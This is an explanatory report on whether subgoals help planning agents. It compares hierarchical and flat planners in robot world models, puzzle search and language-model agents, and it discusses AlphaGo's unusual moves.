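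where h is the horizon and the bars stand for the distance between the two lists. It might start with 300 random sequences, predict where each would end, keep the 30 that end nearest the goal, and draw 300 new ones from around the average of those 30. After some 30 rounds, the robot carries out the first few actions of the best plan, takes a new picture and plans again. A golfer could practise putting in much the same way, by hitting ten balls at random strengths, keeping the three that stopped nearest the hole and trying ten more strengths close to those.

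The search gets harder as the horizon grows because the number of possible sequences multiplies with every step. Resampling helps by letting the planner improve a partly right sequence, but only if some of the early samples are noticeably better than the rest.

Prediction errors build up over a long rollout, which *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists among the main difficulties of flat planning. Search also magnifies these errors, because the planner picks the sequence with the best predicted end, and that prediction is often too optimistic. If 1,000 sequences actually end equally far from the goal and the model's errors are random, the best-looking one will on average seem better than it is by about 3.2 times the typical error.

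*Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026) tested how far ahead a flat planner should look. The planner used a small world model, LeWorldModel, on Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a given position. With the start and the goal 75 steps apart, the planner succeeded in 18.0 per cent of attempts when it looked 25 steps ahead, 10.7 per cent when it looked 50 steps ahead, and 3.3 per cent when it looked all the way to the goal. It examined 9,000 sequences per plan in each case, so looking further ahead may have hurt because of prediction errors, too little search, or both.

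### A search over subgoals first

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) tests part of LeCun's 2022 proposal with HWM, a two-level planner he helped develop. HWM adds a second world model, which predicts from one waypoint in a recording to the next instead of from one action to the next. Another network compresses the primitive actions between two waypoints into a *macro-action*, a short list of numbers; four were enough for a real robot arm.

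The upper level uses the cross-entropy method to find macro-actions m₁, …, m_H that should lead to the goal. The state it predicts after the first of them becomes the subgoal:

w = F₂(m₁; z₁).

The lower level then searches for primitive actions that minimise ‖F₁(a₁, …, a_h; z₁) − w‖. Both levels search again as new pictures arrive. Unlike SHARSA, HWM has no policy trained to propose subgoals or reach them.

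The upper model is useful because it needs fewer predictions to cover the same time. In recordings of robot arms, the ordinary model needed up to 16 predictions to look two seconds ahead, and the upper model needed one. The ordinary model was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the upper model was more accurate beyond a second and a half.

On Push-T, the flat planner's success rate fell from 84 per cent at 25 steps to 17 per cent at 75, while HWM's fell from 89 to 61. HWM could match or beat the flat planner with as little as a third of the planning compute. HWM, which plans at two levels, has more parameters, so the researchers also tested a flat model of about the same size. It did no better than the smaller flat model, and did worse at 50 steps. HWM also did better over long distances in mazes. It solved 83 per cent of the hardest ones, but the paper gives the flat planner's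 score as 44 per cent in one comparison and 63 per cent in another, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

The robot arm results show another reason to use subgoals. To move a cup, the arm first has to reach for it, which can make the scene look less like the goal picture. The flat planner scores a plan by how far its outcome is from that picture, so it tends to avoid this detour. It failed in all 50 attempts, while HWM succeeded in 70 per cent. When the researchers gave the flat planner a picture of the hand at the cup as a subgoal, followed by the final picture, its success rate rose to 80 per cent. So its world model could predict the necessary movements, but its search did not find them without an intermediate target.

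But distance from a picture is a crude measure of progress. A good value function would score a hand on the cup as closer to success than a hand over an empty shelf, and a flat planner that used one might not need the extra picture. These experiments did not include such a planner. The researchers did test a flat learner with a value function on Push-T, where it succeeded in only 7.5 per cent of attempts at 75 steps, but it acted without searching ahead.

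### When the search finds bad subgoals

Caselli and colleagues added a similar upper level to LeWorldModel, leaving the original model unchanged. The resulting planner did worse than the flat planner at all three distances on Push-T. To find out why, they replaced its subgoals with states from recordings of successful attempts. At 50 steps, success rose to 73.3 per cent, compared with 52.7 per cent for the flat planner. The lower level could therefore carry out good subgoals that the upper level was failing to supply.

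They then compared the upper model's predictions with two successive states in the recordings, the second of which was the goal. With the recorded agent's macro-actions, the model's squared error was 0.081 for the first state and 0.216 for the second. With macro-actions chosen by the search, the errors were 0.347 and 0.011. The search's macro-actions seemed to lead almost exactly to the goal, but through an intermediate state far from the recorded one. A different but workable route would also have raised the first error. However, when the researchers turned the subgoals back into pictures, many were blurred and did not show a position that the agent could reach.

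In training, the upper model had seen only macro-actions that stood for real sequences of actions. The search was free to try any list of numbers, including ones that stood for nothing the agent could do. The repair was to start each candidate from a recorded example:

candidate = recorded macro-actions + a small random change.

HWM has a weaker safeguard of this kind. It keeps each number in a macro-action within the range that covers most of the training examples, but numbers that are each within range can still form an impossible combination.

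Caselli and colleagues also tried *staged execution*, in which the planner chooses a list of subgoals once, at the start, and works through it. The table gives percentage success rates on Push-T.

| Planner | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat planner in the HWM study | 84 | 55 | 17 |
| HWM | 89 | 78 | 61 |
| Flat planner with LeWorldModel | 94.0 | 52.7 | 18.0 |
| Unrepaired hierarchy | 89.3 | 38.7 | 15.3 |
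| Repaired hierarchy | 88.7 | 48.7 | 32.7 |
| Repaired hierarchy, staged execution | 70.7 | 64.0 | 22.0 |

The best repaired version beat the flat planner by 11.3 percentage points at 50 steps and by 14.7 at 75. Staged execution helped at 50 steps, perhaps because constant replanning had disrupted good plans, but at 75 steps it did worse than replanning because the agent could no longer correct a bad list.

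Extra search may explain part of the gains over the flat planner. At 50 steps, each upper-level search examined 60,000 candidates and each lower-level search 27,000, compared with the flat planner's 9,000. The researchers also reported the best of several settings for each planner and tried more settings for the hierarchy. The benefit of the repair is clearer, because the repaired and unrepaired hierarchies had the same search budget.

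In a second task, moving a cube, the flat planner's success rate did not collapse as distance increased. At 75 steps, the flat planner succeeded in 53.3 per cent of attempts, the unrepaired hierarchy in 66.7 per cent and the repaired one in 69.3 per cent. A hierarchy can therefore help in some tasks even without the repair. Caselli and colleagues also noted that HWM had used a larger model on Push-T, and they did not regard their results as a general case against hierarchy.

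### Predicting subgoals without a search

Another way to avoid impossible subgoals is to learn from successful attempts which subgoals to predict. *FF-JEPA* (Masip, Swinnen and colleagues, 2026) added a predictor trained this way to LeWorldModel. Every 25 steps, it predicts from the current state what a successful agent's state would be 25 steps later. LeWorldModel then searches for actions that lead to that state.

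With 75 steps to go on Push-T, the better of the two versions succeeded in 91.8 per cent of attempts and the flat planner in 3.5 per cent. From random starting positions, the better version succeeded in 82.4 per cent of attempts, while the flat planner never succeeded. The other version did almost as well in both tests. It took about 2 milliseconds to predict a subgoal, while the search for actions took more than 900 milliseconds.

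These scores are not comparable with HWM's. The block always had to reach the same final position, and the predictor had learned from thousands of successful demonstrations of putting it there, so it did not need a goal picture. Masip and colleagues did not test a flat policy trained to imitate the same demonstrations, so part of the gain may come from the demonstrations.

In *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models*, Xiang and Liu (2026) kept HWM's trained models and replaced only the upper-level search with a small network that proposes subgoals from the current state and the goal. Success rose by 19 to 36 percentage points on three of four simulated tasks and stayed the same on the fourth, and the whole planner ran 1.3 to 4.4 times as fast. HWM's advantage in those tasks therefore did not come from searching over subgoals, because a network could propose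 better ones directly.

More search can also help. In *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (2026), a two-level planner did better as its designers increased the number of samples at each level. Adding noise as a safeguard also consistently raised success.

### Puzzles and proofs

In a puzzle with known rules, a planner can predict the result of every action exactly. Subgoals can still help, because the planner's estimate of how far each position is from a solution may be wrong.

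In *Subgoal Search For Complex Reasoning Tasks*, Czechowski, Odrzygóźdź and colleagues (2021) trained a network on solved problems to propose states three or four steps closer to a solution. A second component looked for actions that led to each proposed state. If the component found none, the planner discarded the state. A value function estimated how many steps remained from each of the other states, and the planner continued from the one with the fewest. This is best-first search with subgoals in place of single actions.

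One study tested a planner with subgoals on Sokoban, Rubik's Cube and INT, a set of inequalities to prove in which a single step can offer up to a million actions. For proofs of 15 steps, the planner solved 91 per cent after visiting 100 states, compared with 24 per cent for ordinary best-first search. With 400 states, ordinary search reached 47 per cent, while the planner with subgoals stayed at 91. On Rubik's Cube, the planner with subgoals solved nearly every problem, while ordinary search solved fewer than one in ten.

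The researchers suggested that errors in the value function mattered less when steps were longer. In INT, the function gave a worse value to a position one step closer to a solution 32 per cent of the time, but to a position four steps closer only 2 per cent of the time. In Sokoban, moving one step closer raised the estimated value by 1.34 on average, while the estimates for similar positions at the same true distance varied by 2.43. Errors of that size could easily outweigh the gain from one step, but were less likely to outweigh the gain from four.

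Later planners addressed some of the method's weaknesses. AdaSubS proposes subgoals at several distances and tries the distant ones first, falling back on nearer ones if it gets stuck. HIPS-ε also includes primitive actions in the search, so that the planner cannot miss a solution just because its subgoal generator failed to propose the right subgoal.

*What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?* (Zawalski, Góral et al., 2024), which shares three authors with the Subgoal Search paper, overturned that paper's result for Rubik's Cube. The researchers rebuilt the planners and tuned ordinary best-first search more carefully. From each position, the tuned search tried the most probable moves until their combined probability passed a threshold, rather than trying a fixed number of moves. With this change, it solved nearly every cube, and with a large search budget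 it did slightly better than the planners with subgoals.

The study then changed the conditions to find out when subgoals did help:

- **Inconsistent examples.** When the planners learned from four different ways of solving the cube, those with subgoals won by a wide margin. Some of these methods took up to five times as many moves as others, so the value function received conflicting information about how far a position was from being solved. With examples from a single method, the best planner with subgoals and ordinary search did about equally well.
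- **Bad value estimates.** The researchers added random errors to the value function. Ordinary search deteriorated sharply, while AdaSubS was barely affected. Even with completely random values, Subgoal Search solved about 40 per cent of cubes, because its proposals already led toward a solution.
- **Too many actions.** With 100 copies of every move, ordinary search solved fewer than 30 per cent of cubes. Planners with subgoals did about as well as before. The copies are an artificial obstacle, but INT has a very large number of genuinely different actions, and subgoals were also clearly better there.
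- **Dead ends.** In Sokoban, positions from which the puzzle could no longer be solved made up 18.5 per cent of those that ordinary best-first search visited, and 8.9 per cent for AdaSubS.

Zawalski and colleagues also found that the way researchers measured search could make subgoal methods look better than they were. Some studies had counted only the subgoals a planner visited, leaving out the states between them. By that count, Subgoal Search seemed far better than ordinary search on Sokoban, but the two were similar when every state was counted. The 2021 study had also left out the intermediate states on Sokoban, on the grounds that finding the actions between subgoals took less than 1 per cent of the running time.

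These planners all build a plan from the start toward the goal. The maze planner of Parascandolo and colleagues instead starts from the middle, then divides each half again until the lower level can probably manage every segment. It needed a fifth to a tenth as many training episodes as a planner that chose subgoals from start to finish. The researchers could not successfully train the start-to-finish planner with a simulated four-legged robot because it placed its subgoals too close together. Dividing from the middle produced longer segments where the robot had a clear corridor ahead.

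### When subgoals pay

Subgoals help most when the agent's estimate of progress is poor at long range but reliable nearby. At 25 steps on Push-T, LeWorldModel's flat planner succeeded in 94 per cent of attempts, so a second level could add little. *GEMS* (2026) describes a planner that uses subgoals while the goal is far away and aims straight at the goal once no more than 15 steps remain. HWM did much the same in its mazes. The failures of these flat robot planners are weak evidence about whether AlphaZero needs subgoals, because AlphaZero has exact rules and a value function trained on millions of games.

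The agent must also be able to reach the subgoals. Subgoal Search can check this in advance because it has the rules of the environment, and it discarded about half of its proposed subgoals on Rubik's Cube and INT. A robot planning with a learned model can't be sure that a subgoal is reachable. In HWM, macro-actions encoded with too few numbers could not describe a useful plan, while those with too many led to subgoals that the lower level had trouble reaching. Four numbers worked best on the robot arm.

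Even a reachable subgoal is of little use if the lower level lacks the skill to carry it out. In the HWM experiments, Octo, a robot policy that does not plan with a world model, received the same hand-made pictures of the grasp as the flat planner. Octo moved the cup in 20 per cent of attempts and a box in 10 per cent, while the flat planner moved each object in 80 per cent. Parascandolo and colleagues similarly noted that searching over subgoals in their maze planner cannot compensate for a lower level that is unable to reach some states.

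## Language-model agents with and without written subgoals

The robot and puzzle planners above each handle one kind of task. Today's most general planning agents are language models with tools. They can read files, run code or use websites, and they take their goal as an ordinary sentence. Their primitive action is a single tool call, such as opening a file.

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a program. In one continuous run, known as a ReAct loop, the model writes a little reasoning, makes a tool call, reads the result and repeats until it has finished. In a plan-and-execute arrangement, the model first writes the whole plan (reproduce the bug, find the cause, change the code, run the tests) and then carries it out. In a planner–worker arrangement, one copy of the model divides up the task and other copies do the parts. A model can also keep a task list that it revises after each result.

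Even a continuous run may contain subgoals. The model can write "I need to find the right file first" in its reasoning, or look ahead without writing anything, as it does when writing rhymes. Comparisons between these arrangements therefore test whether it helps to write subgoals down in advance and hold the agent to them, not whether an agent can manage without any subgoals.

### A plan in the prompt and a plan in the program

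Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, compared the arrangements using the same models, tools and step budgets. The tasks were household chores in a simulated home (ALFWorld), errands on websites (Mind2Web and WebArena) and real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified). In one condition, the model wrote a plan and then worked in the usual loop with the plan in its prompt. In others, a program enforced the plan; the planner–worker program, for example, gave each subgoal to a worker in turn and combined the results. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

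| Tasks | Model | No written plan | Plan in the prompt | Planner and workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 84.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6 | 53.5 | 54.0 | 71.4 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma-4 | 11.2 | 15.3 | 60.0 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4 | 38.4 | 36.0 | 44.2 |
| SWE-bench | Qwen3.6 | 17.9 | 22.3 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench | Gemma-4 | 12.7 | 12.6 | 29.0 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 45.5 | 47.2 | 53.7 |
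| WebArena | Qwen3.6 | 33.2 | 33.8 | 39.5 |
| WebArena | Gemma-4 | 31.8 | 30.4 | 37.8 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 5.8 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Mind2Web | Qwen3.6 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Mind2Web | Gemma-4 | 5.1 | 4.3 | 8.3 |

Including a plan in the prompt made little difference, and success was lower with the plan in six of the twelve cases. The planner–worker program did better than the continuous run in ten cases, often by a wide margin.

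One reason is that agents with a plan in the prompt often departed from it. On ALFWorld, they carried out plans of four or five steps in order 37 to 50 per cent of the time, and plans of six or seven steps only 5 to 21 per cent of the time. These figures are rough, because the automatic check agreed only weakly with human annotators, who agreed only weakly with each other. The plans themselves looked good to another language model, which rated DeepSeek-V4's prompt plans on ALFWorld 2.84 out of 3. It rated DeepSeek-V4's planner–worker plans slightly lower, although the planner–worker program solved far more tasks.

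Enforcing a plan can also hurt performance. On WebArena, DeepSeek-V4 solved 45.5 per cent of tasks in a continuous run, 37.2 per cent when it had to follow a fixed plan, and 38.9 per cent with a task list that it revised as it went. But on ALFWorld, the revised list raised the same model's success rate from 44.0 to 63.3 per cent.

The best results on ALFWorld and WebArena mostly came from a program that wrote several plans, carried out each one and had a judge pick the best attempt. Because this program had more attempts than the other arrangements, Oota and colleagues also gave the continuous agent three runs and the same judge. The multi-plan program still did better, by 12 to 38 percentage points on ALFWorld and 15 to 23 on WebArena.

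The experiment does not show which part of the planner–worker program helped. The program made the agent complete one subgoal before starting the next, but it also divided the work among workers and added model calls for planning and combining results. Because of these extra calls, agents with equal step budgets may not have used equal amounts of computation.

A very small model may be unable to use a plan. *HiPER* (2026) reports that a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 8.3 per cent of ALFWorld tasks in the ordinary loop, but only 2.9 per cent when it was instructed to plan first. Reinforcement learning with those instructions reversed the effect, and with one standard training method the planning version finished 13.1 percentage points ahead.

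### The same amount of thinking

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) controlled computation more tightly by capping the total reasoning tokens each arrangement could use. Their questions required several linked facts, such as which river flows through the birthplace of a certain hall's architect. A single agent could use all its tokens on one line of reasoning. In the planner–worker version, a planner divided the question into steps, workers shared the token limit and passed their results along, and a final call wrote the answer.

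With 1,000 tokens, the single agent answered 41.8 per cent of questions correctly on average, and the planner–worker version answered 37.9 per cent. With 10,000 tokens, the figures were 42.6 and 38.7 per cent. The planner–worker version was ahead only with 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning. Dividing the question lowered accuracy. Three other designs gave every worker the whole question and had them debate, take different roles or answer independently. With 10,000 tokens, these designs nearly matched the single agent, scoring 42.0 to 42.3 per cent, while a version that split the question into parallel parts scored 39.9 per cent.

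Tran and Kiela explain this with a result from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent has read and written, and M the messages that one worker passes to the next. Since M is computed from C alone,

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. An editor who reads only the reporters' summaries cannot learn more than one who reads all their notes.

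The result assumes that the agent makes perfect use of what it has read, but an agent with a very long context may well miss something important. To test this, Tran and Kiela replaced some of the context's tokens with random ones. The single agent still did better when 30 per cent were replaced, but the planner–worker version was clearly better at 70 per cent. Adding irrelevant sentences did not put the planner–worker version ahead. The questions needed no tools and only short chains of reasoning, so the results may not apply to an agent that works on software for hours.

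The choice of opponent matters as well. *PACE* (2026) reanalysed earlier comparisons, including one in which systems of several agents beat a single attempt in 42 per cent of cases but beat a vote among several attempts by one agent in only 25 per cent. (Both figures lean toward the single agent, because the original study published only its best scores.)

### Compounding error and checks between steps

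Errors compound over an agent's actions just as they do over a world model's predictions. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and never corrects a mistake, it completes 100 steps with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

An agent that is 99 per cent reliable at each step can complete a task of about 69 steps half the time (ln 0.5 / ln 0.99). At 99.9 per cent reliability, the number rises to 693, so a gain of less than one percentage point per step makes the feasible task ten times as long.

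Checks along the way change the calculation. Suppose a check catches nine errors in ten and never rejects correct work, and the agent repeats the stretch since the last check whenever it finds an error. For the same 100 steps at 99 per cent reliability:

| Checks | Probability that the result is right | Average number of steps carried out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 100 |
| At the end only | 85% | 233 |
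| After every 10 steps | 90% | 109 |
| After every step | 90% | 101 |

Frequent checks help mainly by reducing the work the agent has to repeat. An intermediate result can therefore be useful because somebody can check it, even if the agent did not need it to find the plan. The calculation assumes that the agent can undo its mistakes, as it can when drafting a program but not after sending an email.

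It also assumes that the error rate stays constant. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this with a task that required no planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time.

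The error rate rose as the task went on, partly because the models' own mistakes made further mistakes more likely. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, accuracy at turn 100 fell, including in larger models. Removing the earlier turns from the record reduced this effect. Models trained to reason at length before answering were not affected, even when every earlier total was wrong.

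Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would make about one error every 10,000 steps and would still have practically no chance of completing a million steps without a mistake.

### A million moves in the Tower of Hanoi

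*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving 20 disks this way takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

MAKER used a separate model call for every move. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. For each move, the system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, all s moves are right with probability

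[1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ.

With one error in 1,000 answers and no voting, the chance of a perfect game is practically zero. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to about 35 per cent, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9 per cent. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three and used GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model. The final sequence of moves contained no errors.

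Voting fails if the model keeps making the same mistake. The system therefore discarded very long or badly formatted answers, which were more often wrong in the same way. One move still took 18 rounds of voting.

Voting was affordable because the steps were short. If each call had to produce 10,000 moves, two calls would rarely agree on every move, and the whole task would cost more than 10,000 times as much by the researchers' formula. The same lack of agreement may explain why Sinha and colleagues gained little from majority voting on turns with many additions.

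MAKER's result provides little evidence about planning, because the researchers supplied the strategy. It is also weak evidence for subgoals, because in each call the model chose a single primitive action from the current position by a fixed rule and didn't have to aim for an intermediate position. By this report's definitions, MAKER is closer to a flat agent with very thorough checks than to a hierarchical one.

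### Anthropic's coding agents

Laboratories have published their own accounts of agents that work for hours. In *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), Anthropic describes a system in which a planner expanded a short request into a specification, a generator wrote the program, and an evaluator tested it and reported faults. The results rest on a handful of programs, and the engineer who built the system also judged them.

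The first test was to build a program for making simple video games. Claude Opus 4.5 alone produced one whose game did not respond to the controls. The full system, which divided the work into ten stages called sprints, produced a working game at more than 20 times the cost. The planner had also expanded the request into 16 features, so the two runs did not have quite the same goal. Anthropic kept the planner's specification general to keep a wrong technical detail at the start from spreading through the rest of the work.

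When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer removed the sprints. The new version built a music-production program in about four hours for $124, and the generator worked coherently for more than two of those hours without dividing the task into sprints. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had tended to wrap up its work early as its context filled, so the system had regularly started a fresh agent with notes from the last one. Opus 4.5 had already made these restarts unnecessary. The engineer kept the planner because the generator attempted too little without it. The evaluator still found missing features, though it had become unnecessary for easier tasks.

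This suggests that better models need less help dividing up their work, but the engineer changed the model, the task and the system between the two reported runs. A fair test would have compared Opus 4.6 with and without sprints on the same requests.

### METR's time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that agents can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time that human experts typically need for tasks the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

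METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Nearly all of those tasks are in software and research, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) warns that AI capabilities differ greatly between kinds of task. Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for most work. If an agent failed at a constant rate per hour of human work and completed 16-hour tasks 50 per cent of the time, it would reach 80 per cent on tasks of about five hours and 99 per cent on tasks of 14 minutes.

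The measurements do not show whether subgoals lengthened the horizons. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran most models in the same agent program, so the comparison varies the model rather than the way it divides a task. The original paper attributes the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use, but an agent could improve in all these ways with or without subgoals.

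### Planning aid or memory aid

A written subgoal might help an agent find a better route to the goal, or it might make up for a limited memory by keeping the next task in view and sparing the agent a long record full of old mistakes. The evidence for the memory explanation is somewhat stronger. Dividing a question into steps lowered accuracy when the context was clean but helped when it was badly corrupted. Removing old turns reduced errors even when the plan was given. If the main benefit came from thinking of the subgoals, a good plan in the prompt should have helped Oota and colleagues' agents more than it did.

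However, those agents often failed to follow the plan, so its subgoals had little chance to help. In principle, an agent also does not need to plan in advance. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) shows that an agent acting step by step can match the success rate of the same model planning ahead, though it may not do so in practice.

It is unclear whether the benefit shrinks as models improve. On SWE-bench, where Gemma-4 scored lowest in a continuous run and DeepSeek-V4 scored highest, the planner–worker program added 16.3 points for Gemma-4, 15.1 for Qwen3.6 and 5.8 for DeepSeek-V4. On WebArena, the strongest model gained the most, 8.2 points, while the weakest gained 6.0. These models come from different developers and differ in more than ability, and none was among the strongest available in 2026.

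A better test would compare four agents on tasks that take people from ten minutes to several days, using successive models from one developer and giving each agent the same total number of tokens and the same checks on its work. The first agent would work in one continuous run. The second would start afresh at regular intervals, with notes on what it had done but no list of subgoals. The third would keep its full record and have to complete written subgoals in order. The fourth would have both the subgoals and the fresh starts. If fresh starts alone brought most of the gain, subgoals would mainly be a memory aid.

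The long tasks matter because subgoals can't show a benefit on tasks a model already completes without them. If newer models gained nothing from subgoals on tasks of any length, subgoals would have only made up for the limits of earlier models. If the gain disappeared on one-hour tasks but returned on tasks of several days, agents would still need subgoals for the longest work they could attempt.

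## What unusual superhuman Go play shows

Unlike language-model agents, which can put their subgoals into words, Go programs play without stating any aim. Some of their moves have looked so odd to professionals that spectators thought the programs planned differently, going straight for the win without stages. The best-known examples come from AlphaGo's March 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. AlphaGo, DeepMind's forerunner of AlphaZero, won by four games to one.

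AlphaGo's design had no separate level for picking subgoals, but its networks might still have formed subgoals in training. Its strange moves are evidence against this only if an agent with subgoals would have been unlikely to play them.

### Five games in Seoul

In Go, two players take turns placing stones, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. In this match, White receives 7.5 extra points for moving second, and the half point rules out a draw. A win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty.

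On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to a white one. Players usually avoided such moves because they let the opponent take territory nearer the edge. According to *stonefight at the goke corral* (2016), the commentator Michael Redmond, a professional player, thought at first that someone had transmitted the move wrongly. Google later put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. About 325 points were empty, so a person placing a stone at random would have chosen that point about 30 times as often.

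The estimate presumably came from a network trained to imitate human players. Google's *AlphaGo* describes one that learned from 30 million expert moves and predicted the human's move 57 per cent of the time.

On the tenth anniversary of the match, DeepMind's chief executive wrote that the stone was in exactly the right position for AlphaGo to win about a hundred moves later, and called this a display of incredible foresight (Hassabis, 2026, *From games to biology and beyond*). The stone was probably useful in a great many possible continuations, and the actual game was one of them. AlphaGo can't have foreseen those hundred moves one by one. Even if it could predict each of them with probability 0.8, it would get the whole sequence right with probability 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10 billion.

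AlphaGo also played quiet moves that seemed to give up points for nothing. In *go lives*, Lantz remembers people calling them "slack". All five games ended in resignation, according to *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, so there was no final margin to show how many points these moves lost, if any.

AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the fourth game. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) reported at the time that Lee then played a brilliant move 78 and AlphaGo made a mistake at move 79. AlphaGo's play got worse from there. Kierulf's *Wishful Thinking* lists moves 87 and 161 among the bad ones. Both were threats that Lee could easily refute, and they lost AlphaGo points or later opportunities. Lee won after 180 moves.

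Google put the chance of a human playing Lee Sedol's move 78 at 1 in 10,000, the same as for AlphaGo's move 37. Lee, a human champion, presumably does think in stages, so we can infer little about whether a player used subgoals from a move that hardly any person would play.

### Explaining a move by the win it leads to

After the second game, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2016) suggested in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* that the games had only looked even. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. Lee's chances might therefore have shrunk steadily from early on, while professionals who judged the position largely by territory thought the game was even until it turned against him.

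Yudkowsky drew a comparison with chess. Describing early chess programs as if they had habits, such as moving the queen too often, helped people predict their moves. As the programs improved, this stopped working, and the only explanation left for a move was that it led to a win. He imagined a time machine that checks the future and outputs a winning move. A human master trying to guess a modern chess program's next move can do no better than guess what the time machine would output.

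If a professional thinks move X is best and a superhuman Go program plays Y, spectators should conclude that the professional has misjudged X or Y. The program may fall short of perfect play, but no human can tell in advance where, a property Yudkowsky called *instrumental efficiency*. Similarly, share prices are often wrong in hindsight, but an ordinary investor can't predict which way they will move.

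This is a claim about what an observer can predict. Yudkowsky noted that an ordinary computation produced AlphaGo's moves, and that computation could have included subgoals. If a Go program chose excellent subgoals and carried them out well, human observers would also be unable to predict anything except that it would win.

After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, Yudkowsky added that the loss had at least partly invalidated his post. The games might have looked close because of a quirk in AlphaGo's search method rather than because it played very efficiently. He now thought that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", and that its stupid-looking moves were mostly too clever for people to understand but sometimes really were stupid. He still applied the same argument to chess programs, which had been far beyond human players for years.

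### A sure win or a large one

Suppose a player has two moves to choose from. A solid move wins 94 per cent of the time, by 1.5 points on average. A fighting move wins 88 per cent of the time, by 15 points on average. When they fail, suppose the solid move loses by 2 points and the fighting move by 20. The average margins over all games are then

solid: 0.94 × 1.5 − 0.06 × 2 = 1.29 points,

fighting: 0.88 × 15 − 0.12 × 20 = 10.8 points.

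A program like AlphaGo chooses a solid move over a fight for more territory when fighting would raise its risk of losing from 6 to 12 per cent. A player with the subgoal "gain territory" would fight. To spectators who count territory, the program seems to have given up more than nine points.

But the choice does not show whether the player has subgoals. A flat agent, which has no intermediate aims, would also pick the fight if it were rewarded for its final margin. And a player with the subgoal "settle the position so that nothing can go wrong" would pick the solid move.

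Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, made both kinds of choice in July 2026. He played three games against KataGo, a superhuman open-source program, starting with two extra stones, a handicap worth about 18 points. He won two of them, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). In the third game, he let his estimated lead shrink from 18.5 points to 11.5. The Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz that Shin had usually given up these points on purpose, to simplify the rest of the game. In the second game, Shin could have connected his stones and waited, but he cut a large white group in two. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reported that the fight could widen his lead but, by KataGo's calculations, lowered his chance of winning. Shin won that game by 4.5 points.

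People had also seen the cautious style before. Fan Hui, a professional who lost to AlphaGo in 2015 and then worked with DeepMind, called the program "a new Lee Changho", according to American Go E-Journal's *Fan Hui 2P* (2016). Lee Changho was a Korean champion famous for calm play and for preferring a narrow, safe win to a large, risky one.

KataGo offers a rough test of whether AlphaGo's objective caused its slack moves. It learns by playing against itself, as AlphaZero does, but it also estimates the final margin in points, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. Morse says it uses this estimate when choosing moves. A simple objective of this kind, though not KataGo's exact formula, is

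U = P(win) + λ × (average margin),

where λ is the weight given to each point. In the example, the program switches to the fighting move once λ exceeds 0.06 / 9.51, or about 0.0063, which makes a point worth 0.63 percentage points of winning chance. A smaller weight leaves that choice as it was but still gets rid of pointless losses. If two moves both win 99.9 per cent of the time, one by 3 points and the other by 10, a program that counts only wins has no reason to prefer either. With any positive λ it takes the 10.

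Morse says that KataGo no longer plays slack moves as AlphaGo did. Its designer changed the objective and did not add a level for subgoals, so the objective is the best explanation for AlphaGo's slack moves. The two programs also differ in other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

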